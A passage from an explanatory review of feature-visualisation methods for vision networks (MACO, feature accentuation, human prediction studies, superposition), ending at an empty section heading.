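Random transformations between steps avoid both drawbacks, because a pattern persists only if it raises the response in many positions. In the simplified filter with irregular weights of +1 and −1, for example, tiny changes matched to the weights raised the response by about 1,505. If the changed picture moves by one pixel, the changes no longer line up with the weights, so about half of them lower the response and the total gain falls to within a few units of 0. A broad dark patch still covers mostly the same place after such a shift, so its effect remains.

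Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) applies similar transformations when visualising the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

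### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues also had the search adjust waves instead of pixels, an approach called Fourier parameterisation. Any image is a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark bands with a particular spacing and direction. The Fourier transform, F, finds the strength and position of every wave in an image, and its inverse, F⁻¹, adds the waves together to recover the pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the parameterisation scales the waves to match, which makes the broad ones change faster.

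For example, suppose the gradient of the response over a row of four pixels is (3, −1, 1, −3). This is the sum of a broad pattern B = (1, 1, −1, −1) and twice a fine pattern D = (1, −1, 1, −1), so a step in pixel space adds twice as much D as B. Now suppose the search instead adjusts two numbers, b and d, that change the row by b × B + d × D/4. The response rises by 4 per unit of b and by 2 per unit of d. A step of size 0.1 therefore raises b by 0.4 and d by 0.2, which changes the row by 0.4 × B + 0.05 × D and so adds eight times as much B as D.

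Fine detail can still form if the gradient pushes towards it at every step. Olah and colleagues therefore hesitate to call the method a constraint. It may only speed up the search, or it may lead to different local maxima. They found the resulting pictures much better, especially when combined with random transformations, but say it is hard to compare methods fairly because each needs its own settings.

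### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier parameterisation works well on older networks but not on many newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten visualisations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, the fine waves in these images were much stronger than in photographs. The researchers had not seen this with older networks such as VGG, and adding more transformations did not solve the problem.

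Their method, MACO, takes the strength of the waves out of the search altogether. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the contrast between its bands, and a phase, which says where the bands lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) over random transformations τ

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and f is the response. The search can shift a wave but can't make it stronger, so high-frequency noise can't build up. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The method needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

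Six other classifiers were given visualisations of a ResNet's classes. They assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, but only 20% to 64% of the images made with the recipe of Olah and colleagues. In a study with 174 people, each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which would produce the higher class score. Participants who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images made with the older recipe. The older recipe's group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no visualisations. Both results concern class scores, so they don't show that MACO helps with filters inside a network.

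When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the average class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. They warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, because showing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the statistics of photographs.

Researchers continue to use and revise these methods. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to depict the neurons that contribute to a prediction. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that earlier methods often produce artefacts or repetitive patterns, so they guide the search with feature statistics from real images.

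### The loss function of feature accentuation

None of these methods keeps an image close to a particular photograph. Feature accentuation adds a penalty for moving away from it:

z* = argmax over z of the average over τ of [ f(τ(x)) − λ × ‖g(τ(x)) − g(τ(x₀))‖ ], with x = F⁻¹(z)

The search starts from the waves of the photograph x₀ and adjusts them. At each step, z describes the current image as waves, and x is the same image in pixels. The transformation τ is a random crop, sometimes with added noise. The first term, f(τ(x)), is the response to the transformed image. The method works with a single filter, a class score, or any direction in a layer.

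In the penalty, g(τ(x)) stands for all the activations of an early layer, and the double bars denote their distance from the activations for the original photograph. The number λ weights this distance. With λ = 0.1, a change that moves the activations by 20 improves the objective only if it raises the response by more than 2. At each step the program draws 16 transformations and averages the result.

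Pixel distance ignores how the changes are arranged, though it would be simpler to measure. For example, one picture of 100×100 pixels might have a uniform brightness of 0.50, a second might have a uniform brightness of 0.52, and a third might have vertical stripes, two pixels wide, that alternate between the two values. The uniform pictures are 2.0 apart, but the striped picture is only 1.4 from each of them because it differs from each in only half of its pixels. A person, however, would see the striped picture as the odd one out.

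Distances measured in an early layer match the person's judgment. The 3×3 edge filter gives the same output, 0 everywhere, for both uniform pictures, and 0.06 or −0.06 everywhere for the striped one. An early layer also contains filters for other properties, but Hamblin and colleagues found the same ordering in a real network. With a limit on pixel distance, the search can therefore cover the background with faint patterns, which add little to that distance. When they measured the distance in an early layer instead, the changes were concentrated on the relevant objects and the background changed smoothly.

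The program applies the same crop to the altered image and the photograph, so the distance between their activations is 0 if the image is unchanged. With different crops, the penalty would partly measure the mismatch between the crops. Small crops also act as a magnifying glass, because both terms then depend on only a small part of the picture.

### Choosing λ, the layer and the crops

All three settings can bring back the original failures. When λ is 0, patterns spread across the picture, and when it is very large, the photograph doesn't change. Only a limited range between these extremes is useful. To find this range, Hamblin and colleagues ran 50 photographs through two networks, InceptionV1 and VGG11, with values of λ from a millionth to a million. The useful range differed considerably between the networks but much less between photographs. A researcher can therefore choose λ once for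 a network and layer and use it for many pictures. This is better than tuning λ for each picture, because a researcher who does that can easily stop at whichever version confirms a guess.

The choice of layer for the penalty matters because later layers discard more of the image. Two images can have nearly the same activations in a deep layer and still look quite different, so a penalty there permits large distortions and hallucinated objects. Early layers gave good results. For networks other than InceptionV1, the penalty used the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network.

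Small crops make the altered details sharper, but if only small crops are used, miniature hallucinations appear all over the picture, because a small object in each crop can increase the feature's activation. Mixing crops of all sizes in every step avoids this. In one experiment the crops ranged from 5% to 99% of the permitted box size, but for single cells of an activation map the minimum was 60%.

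The step size also matters, because one that works well when starting from noise can initially move the image so far from the photograph that the search never returns to it. Hamblin and colleagues tried MACO with the magnitudes fixed at those of the photograph, but the pictures were noisier and had less contrast. They suspect that fixing the magnitudes constrains the image too much. For instance, making stripes more prominent normally means strengthening the waves that form them, which MACO does not allow.

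As a basic check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, while amplifying several bird classes in a photograph of a junco. The changes to the photograph first shifted to seemingly arbitrary targets, then disappeared. This shows that the pictures depend on what the network has learned, but not that a viewer will name the pattern correctly.

### The iguana and the school bus

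InceptionV1 gives a photograph of an iguana high scores for several classes. An attribution map can't show what about the animal raises each score, and a synthetic visualisation of a class is hard to relate to the iguana. Feature accentuation turns the iguana into an example of each class, such as a terrapin, so a viewer can see which parts of the animal change and how.

Hamblin and colleagues then amplified the classes whose scores the photograph lowered most, including "school bus". Patterns resembling a school bus appeared, although the low score indicates that the network had found nothing bus-like in the iguana. The gradient shows how to make the image more like a bus, and such a direction usually exists whether or not the image contains anything like one. Someone who saw only the result could therefore mistake the patterns for something the network had found in the photograph.

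A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly has the reverse problem. It is at a local maximum, so no small change can raise the response and the search doesn't change it. Both problems are easy to calculate for the edge filter, and the table shows how far different 3×3 patches have to move to reach its highest response.

| Starting patch | Response at the start | Response at the end | Distance moved |
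|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey (0.5) | 0 | 3 | 1.22 |
| Faint edge (0.4 and 0.6) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Black-to-white edge | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The patch without an edge changes most, and the patch with the clearest edge doesn't change at all. In a deep network the relationship is less regular, but the amount of change still can't measure how much of the feature was in the photograph.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore combine the altered image with an attribution map of the original photograph, which serves as an opacity mask. A filter's own activation map can take the place of the attribution map. They collect the map's values over many photographs, so that strength is comparable between images, and choose a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b from that collection. A place with value u then gets the opacity

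(u − a)/(b − a), but at least 0 and at most 1

With a = 2 and b = 6, the altered image has an opacity of 0.25 where the value is 3, so it shows only faintly there. It is hidden where the value is 2 or less. If no part of the iguana supports "school bus" strongly enough for its value to exceed a, the mask hides all the bus patterns.

The mask's quality depends on the map it comes from, and the mask can't ensure that the amplified pattern is the one that caused the original response. For example, a filter might respond to an iguana's scales, but the search could add a different pattern in the same place that raises the response further, and the mask would not remove it.

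This uncertainty affects the paper's most practical use, explaining misclassifications. InceptionV1 labelled a photograph of a barber shop "truck", and amplifying that feature made the shop's wrinkled curtain look like the side of a truck. In a photograph of archery labelled "chainsaw", amplification turned the arrows' orange tips into a handle and their grey shafts into a blade. It is plausible that the curtain and the arrows caused the errors, and Grad-CAM masks support those locations. But amplifying "truck" would produce truck-like patterns in many photographs, so someone would have to cover or replace the curtain to confirm that it caused the error.

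### Tests with people and monkeys

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether amplified images help people predict what a filter responds to. They chose 50 channels at random from layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 and recorded their activations for the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. For each channel, they selected a target, a photograph crop that activated the channel strongly but possibly for an unusual reason. Among the crops that produced the channel's 1,000 highest activations, the target was the one whose activations across the layer's channels were least similar to those of the channel's top image.

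Participants saw an amplified version of the target, the top image, or no explanation, depending on their group. They then chose which of two new crops would activate the channel more. Both crops had layer activations similar to the target's, but one produced an activation of 0 in the channel. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Channels on which the group did best |
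|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 17 |
| Top image | 97 | 55.9% | 14 |
| Amplified image | 98 | 58.4% | 22 |

Amplified images had a 2.5-point advantage over top images in a test designed around targets that the top image was unlikely to explain. The paper reports p = 0.021 from a t-test but doesn't make clear which groups it compares. The published standard errors of about 5 points don't show whether the advantage is real either, because they equal the standard error of a single two-way question answered by 97 or 98 people, and an average over 50 questions should be more precise. On 17 channels, people with no explanation did at least as well as both other groups. The experiment suggests that amplified images help with unusual cases, but participants still chose wrongly about four times in ten.

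Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared ordinary and robust networks more directly by recording neural activity in areas of the macaque visual cortex that respond to faces. For each recording site, they fitted two models to predict its activity, one using an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other a robust ResNet-50. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used feature accentuation to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to raise or lower the activity in steps, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

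The activity followed the steps more closely for images from the robust network, with an average correlation of 0.855 compared with 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the values were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

The ordinary network's images may still represent that network accurately, since it may depend on fur where the monkey's neurons depend on contours. Feature accentuation can make an ordinary network's preferences visible without making them resemble those of a primate brain. A person who names the most obvious object in such an image may therefore name something the network doesn't use.

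Some recent work avoids the difficulty by starting with a robust network. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses a robust ResNet-50 to design image changes that alter the activity of groups of neurons. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients, and its tests on photographs also use a robust ResNet-50. For each of 12 output units, it looks for images that differ greatly from a photograph but produce the same response, and for images that stay close to the photograph but silence the unit. The first kind of image shows which properties the unit ignores, which amplification alone can't reveal.

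### Changing the activations and rebuilding the image

Feature-map inversion works in the opposite direction to feature augmentation. It first changes the activations, and then looks for an image that would produce them. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*, run a photograph through the classifier VGG-19 and record all the activation maps of a layer. To study filter l, they replace its map by the sum of all the maps and set every other map to 0:

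target map of filter l = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_C

target map of every other filter = 0

They then search for the image whose activations have the smallest squared distance from these targets. They tested this on two photographs, one of the Golden Gate Bridge and one of a German riverside, inverting the first five maps of each of five layers. Each filter gave the same texture in both photographs. Early layers gave simple textures with little colour variation, and later layers gave more colourful and intricate ones.

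Xia and colleagues conclude that every filter extracts a specific texture, but they show only 25 of the network's 5,504 filters. Their way of constructing the target also favours this conclusion. Suppose filter A outputs 4 on the left of a photograph and 0 on the right, and filter B outputs 0 and 2. The target for A is 4 on the left and 2 on the right, so the search has to put A's pattern on the right as well, where A did not respond at all. The school bus problem therefore follows from the method. Even a filter that detects a single object would have to fire wherever any filter fired, and repeating its pattern across the picture produces something like a texture. The results show what kind of pattern a filter responds to most strongly, but not what it responded to in the photograph.

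A method from 2026 also edits activations and turns them back into a picture, but it changes them in proportion to what was there. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, study vision transformers, which represent each patch of a photograph as a list of numbers h. A sparse autoencoder describes h as a combination of directions. To examine one direction w, whose activation in the patch is z, they multiply z by a factor γ and leave everything else alone:

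h_new = h + (γ − 1) × z × w

If z is 2, setting γ to 3 adds 4 × w, and setting it to 0 removes the feature by subtracting 2 × w. If z is 0, changing γ has no effect, so this method cannot add a school bus feature to a patch that had none. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered patches into an image. No search adjusts the pixels, so there is no gradient noise to suppress. The drawback, which Olah and colleagues noted for generative models, is that some of what appears in the picture may come from the decoder.

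Gu and colleagues tested the pictures on 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a feature's top images and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Adding pictures in which they had weakened and strengthened the feature raised the model's accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 3.3 points in the other. Adding unaltered photographs with low activations raised it in all eight, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and helped more than the altered pictures in most of the comparisons. The benchmark tests only a language model, and people might benefit differently.

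## The case that unaltered photographs explain a filter as well or better

The language model in Gu and colleagues' benchmark usually gained more from extra unaltered photographs than from altered ones. Several experiments with people had similar results. In these experiments, a picture explains a filter if it helps someone predict how the filter will respond to new images. By this measure, the unaltered images that activate a filter most strongly have done as well as synthetic visualisations or better.

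The measure can expose a picture that is convincing but uninformative, because people who misread the picture will tend to predict badly. People also don't have to name the pattern, which is useful when a filter responds to something that has no name. However, a correct prediction doesn't show how the person arrived at it, and most objections to these experiments are based on this limitation.

### Choosing between two photographs

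Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first test of this kind on the inner layers of a network. They asked ten people familiar with convolutional networks to choose which of two new photographs would activate a filter more. Each person did this for 45 filters of Inception V1 under three conditions. In two conditions, participants saw nine images that activate the filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were photographs in one condition and synthetic visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method in the other. In the third condition, participants saw no explanatory images.

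Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic visualisations. Without either, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because guesses are right half the time, these percentages overstate how much people understood. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic visualisations. With photographs, people also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence.

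A second experiment used 80 filters and 23 participants, and the 13 laypeople among them did about as well as the experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic visualisation. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic visualisations, so the additional photographs helped more than the additional synthetic images. In the first experiment, participants also did better with photographs on nine filters that the researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret, so the choice of filters doesn't explain the difference.

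The synthetic visualisations activated filters about ten times as strongly as the top images did, so they show what a filter prefers far outside the range that photographs reach. Borowski and colleagues also tried stopping the search as soon as the response matched that of a top image, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly any recognisable content.

Photographs did not work better for every filter. For one filter in a late layer, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with photographs, but nine did with synthetic visualisations. The result was reversed for another filter. These results are noisy because there were only ten answers per filter and condition, but they suggest that the two kinds of image can contain different information.

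Borowski and colleagues measured responses before the ReLU, so their weakly activating images are the ones with the most negative average response. These images can contain a pattern that lowers the filter's response. Because the ReLU sets negative responses to zero, participants could use information about the filter that never reaches the rest of the network.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

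Asking people to choose between whole photographs may favour top images. A filter that detects dogs' eyes will have top images full of dogs' faces, and someone who wrongly concludes that it detects faces will still pick the right photograph. A synthetic visualisation is supposed to contain only what drives the filter. If it does, it should help more than top images when people are asked which part of a photograph matters.

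Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activate a filter and made two copies of each, covering about 16% of the image with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the response most in one copy and where it left the response highest in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activates the filter more. For example, if the response is 10 for the original photograph, 3 with the dog's eyes covered and 9 with some grass covered, the right answer is the copy with the covered grass.

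The experiment used 18 units of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers, and five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw different explanatory images:

| Explanatory images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic visualisations | 67% |
| Nine top images | 66–67% |
| Five top images and four synthetic visualisations | 66–67% |
| Nine top images, blurred except for one patch that activates the unit strongly | 66–67% |

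All four kinds of image helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. Simple rules that ignore the explanatory images did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the photograph.

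Synthetic visualisations therefore had no advantage on a question about causes, but neither did top images. Someone who has seen nine photographs that activate a filter can usually recognise another one, but often can't tell which part of it activates the filter. Like heatmaps, the blurred photographs show where the filter responds, but they helped no more than the same photographs without the blur.

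The test's fixed-size square can't cover an eye without covering some of the surrounding face, so the test can't separate patterns that lie close together. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the responses to the two copies differed more. In some pairs the difference was small, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the questions were.

### Larger, newer and robust networks

These experiments both used Inception V1, a comparatively small network. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit could respond to a single pattern, and because networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

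Participants again chose between two photographs with the help of nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each network and recruited crowd workers until 63 had passed the quality checks for each network and condition. They collected 76,000 valid responses.

With top images, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than Inception V1, but most differences between networks were not significant. The researchers chose enough units to detect differences of about 10 points, so the study could have missed smaller ones. The results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than for a decline.

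Zimmermann and colleagues found that synthetic visualisations helped less than top-activating photographs for every network on which they tried them. They left out the transformers, for which they found no convincing way to make such visualisations. The visualisation method had been developed mostly on Inception V1. They adjusted two of its settings automatically for each unit, but the other settings may still have suited some networks better than others.

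One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 made robust by adversarial training. Its synthetic visualisations were substantially more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports Engstrom and colleagues' argument that such training makes these pictures easier to recognise. Even for the robust network, top images were far more helpful than synthetic ones.

Another part of the study weakens the case for top images too. In the main experiment, the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the ranking. For two ResNet-50s, the researchers replaced them with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Only 1% of photographs activate the unit more strongly, but that is still about 12,800 in a training set of 1.28 million. Accuracy dropped sharply with top images and fell almost to chance with synthetic visualisations. The task was harder still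 with photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

The question would be unfair if less extreme photographs activated a unit for different reasons. The researchers checked the activations of 15 units for signs of this and found a single smooth peak in each, with no separate cluster of strongly activating images. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a smooth distribution can still mix photographs of different things. Either way, a high score with extreme photographs is weak evidence about the many images that activate a filter moderately.

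### Right answers from uninformative pictures

A participant can also succeed without understanding what activates a filter. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported using this strategy.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much it helps. They repeated the test on two of the networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. Those photographs contain little or no information about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

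The difference between these two baselines affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline (about 26 points, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50). A lead of a few points in such a test is therefore weak evidence that one network is easier to interpret than another.

Exclusion doesn't fully explain why photographs beat synthetic visualisations. In one condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with synthetic visualisations (64%). The gap was about twice as large when participants also saw weakly activating images and had more examples, and exclusion may account for part of that increase.

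### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In one, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in a short text and rate their confidence. Before either task, they see a synthetic visualisation made with MACO and nine top images, each with a heatmap.

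The study provides only indirect evidence about convolutional filters. It tested six vision transformers, and its features are directions that sparse autoencoders found in the networks' last layers. Its heatmaps are attribution maps rather than activation heatmaps. They come from RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records which visible parts go with a strong response. The study is still relevant because it combines a heatmap with an optimised image and then checks what people have learned.

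To score a click, the researchers compare it with the RISE map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 80% of the pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel brighter than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or about 0.88. A click on one brighter than 40% scores 0.25.

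A score of 0.5 is what a participant gets for clicking on a pixel of average brightness, though Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Random clicks in this example would score 0.35 on average, because most of them would land on the darker 80%. But someone who just clicks on the main object might score well above 0.5, because the researchers chose features that were important for classifying a particular photograph, and such features often respond to the object. Testing a group that saw no explanation would show how much of a score comes from clicking on the main object.

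They scored the descriptions in two ways. For plausibility, the image-and-text model CLIP measured how well a description matched crops from the nine top images. Unrelated descriptions scored 0.19 on average, and the observed scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. For agreement, a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median click score as a percentage, along with the other results:

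| Network | Trained on | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

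The last four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. They are about the same size as ViT-B, but all scored lower on clicks, plausibility and agreement. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps made with another attribution method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

DINOv2 produced the highest confidence but the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. People can evidently feel sure about a feature even when they locate it poorly and each describe it differently. This is a reason not to rely only on confidence ratings, such as those crowd workers gave for Salient ImageNet.

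The study doesn't show whether photographs or synthetic visualisations explain a feature better, because every participant saw both, along with the heatmaps. A high score could come mostly from any one of the three.

### Two properties that went with higher scores

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the networks that go with higher scores. The strongest was locality, the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. They computed it from the RISE maps as

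H = (√n − a/b) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, a is the sum of their absolute values, and b is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map of four pixels, H is 0 if all have the same value, 1 if only one differs from 0, and 0.59 if two are equally bright and the others are 0.

Averaged over each network's features, locality correlated with the click score (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The paper describes these as rank correlations, but six untied networks cannot produce a rank correlation between 0.94 and 1, so they are probably ordinary linear correlations. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that people see one object part or texture in a concentrated response, whereas in a diffuse one they have to guess what several regions have in common.

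The other property was agreement with people's broad judgments of similarity, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this agreement correlated with the three measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On another, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not correlate significantly with the measures.

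With only six networks, one unusual network can change a correlation considerably. The paper reports 33 correlations between properties of networks and the three measures. A few of these could reach p = 0.03 by chance, and the results for broad similarity are at about that level. The evidence for locality is stronger, but locality may accompany some other difference in how the networks were trained.

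The paper's claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability also warrants caution. All six correlations between interpretability and classification or segmentation performance were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. None was significant, but six networks are too few to rule out that more capable networks are harder to interpret.

The 2023 study tested a similar idea on individual units of convolutional networks and found no reliable link between how sharply a unit's activation map peaks and how often people chose the right photograph. The two results are compatible, because the 2023 study compares units and the other compares whole networks. The tasks also differ, since a person can choose the right photograph without knowing where in it the unit responds, but must know this to click on the right place. Locality may therefore matter more for predicting where a filter responds than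 how strongly.

### What the results mean for amplified photographs

Supporters of feature augmentation can reply that the synthetic visualisations in these experiments started from noise, whereas an amplified photograph keeps its original scene and needn't drive the filter as far beyond its normal range. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. In Hamblin and colleagues' experiment, amplified images did only slightly better than top images.

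The easy questions cast more doubt on the scores of 80% or 90% than on the ranking of the methods. Synthetic visualisations lost nearly all their value with harder photographs, so the easy questions weren't masking an advantage for them. However, top images did barely better than guessing in Hamblin and colleagues' test of unusual cases, so they may predict well mainly when the new photograph resembles them.

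People can also predict a filter's response without knowing what causes it. Suppose a filter's top images all show ducks on water. One person concludes that it detects ducks, another that it detects water. Both will correctly choose a new photograph of a duck on a lake over one of a kitchen. Only a photograph that separates the two, such as a duck on grass or an empty lake, can show who has misread the filter. A test that draws its photographs from the extremes of the ranking will contain few of these, so people could score 92% even if many of their readings were wrong.

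Heatmaps and amplified photographs are meant to settle questions such as whether a filter responds to the duck or the water, so the success of top images at prediction doesn't refute the case for using them. But their supporters would need to show that people who see these pictures predict a filter's response better when ducks appear without water, or water without ducks. The covered-patch experiment came closest to testing this, and neither the partly blurred photographs nor the synthetic visualisations gave people an advantage in it.

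None of these four studies showed people an amplified photograph, either alone or with an activation heatmap of the original. Salient ImageNet's crowd workers saw both, but did not predict how the filter would respond to a new image. To measure what the combination adds, an experiment on convolutional filters would need four groups that all see the same top images: one with nothing added, one with heatmaps, one with amplified versions, and one with both. Without the first group, researchers couldn't tell whether a good score was due to the photographs alone.

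## The case that a single filter is the wrong thing to interpret

A heatmap or an amplified image describes a filter well only if the filter detects one pattern, and some filters detect more. Channel 2 in Yosinski and colleagues' network responds to both dog faces and flowers. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. An accurate picture of such a filter can still mislead, because it may show only one of the patterns.

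Some researchers conclude that the filter is the wrong unit to study. At each position, a layer with 256 filters outputs 256 numbers, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. The network may represent flowers as a direction in this space, for example a lot of filter 2, some of filter 40 and a little of filter 112. Each of these filters would respond to flowers and to any other pattern whose direction includes it. Sharper heatmaps or a better optimisation method wouldn't isolate a single pattern, because the filter itself would respond to a mixture.

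### Random combinations of units

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned the practice of inspecting single units. They compared the images that most strongly activate one unit with the images that score highest on a random weighted sum of all the units in a layer. For example, if three units output 2, 0 and 3 and their random weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the score is 1.6. Judged by eye, the images that scored highest on random sums had as much in common as those that most strongly activated single units.

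*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tests this result, taking as its default view that any direction in a layer is about as interpretable as any other. If that view is right, a common theme in a filter's top images is no evidence that the network reserves that filter for the theme.

### Three patterns in two channels

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why a network would mix patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can benefit from representing more patterns than it has neurons (channels, in a convolutional layer), so it stores them as overlapping directions.

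For example, suppose a layer has only channels A and B. At one position, a wheel produces the outputs 4 and 0, an eye 0 and 4, and a leaf 3 and 3. The next layer has three filters that compute A − B, B − A and A + B − 4, each followed by a ReLU:

| At this position | A | B | Wheel filter (A − B) | Eye filter (B − A) | Leaf filter (A + B − 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
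| Eye | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaf | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel and eye | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Channel A responds to wheels and leaves, and channel B to eyes and leaves. The next layer can tell all three patterns apart using these two channels, as long as only one pattern is present. When a wheel and an eye share a position, as in the last row, the leaf filter fires and the wheel and eye filters do not. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

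Superposition therefore helps when patterns rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues consider this realistic for images, because most positions in an image contain neither a curve nor a dog's head. They showed the effect by training small networks to compress five numbers into two and then recover them. When all five numbers were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each number was 0 in 80% of cases, it kept four, stored as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU at the output never stored more numbers than they had dimensions, because they couldn't filter out the interference.

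The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few hundred channels could hold far more than a few hundred patterns with little interference. However, Elhage and colleagues used artificial data, and they say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

A filter can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, points out that a layer may store only as many patterns as it has neurons, but in directions that don't line up with the neurons. Researchers could then separate the patterns by finding as many directions as there are neurons. With superposition, they need more directions than neurons, and they don't know how many.

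In either case, the usual pictures of channel A would be confusing. Its heatmap would be red on the wheels in one photograph and on the leaves in another. An amplified image might exaggerate wheels, leaves or a blend of the two. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes such a blend for one unit, where the search often produced a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, wherever it started. A viewer could easily conclude from the picture that the unit detects dogs being washed. This unit belongs to a fully connected layer, where each unit outputs a single number for the whole image, but the same kind of search produces synthetic visualisations of filters.

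### How top images hide a second pattern

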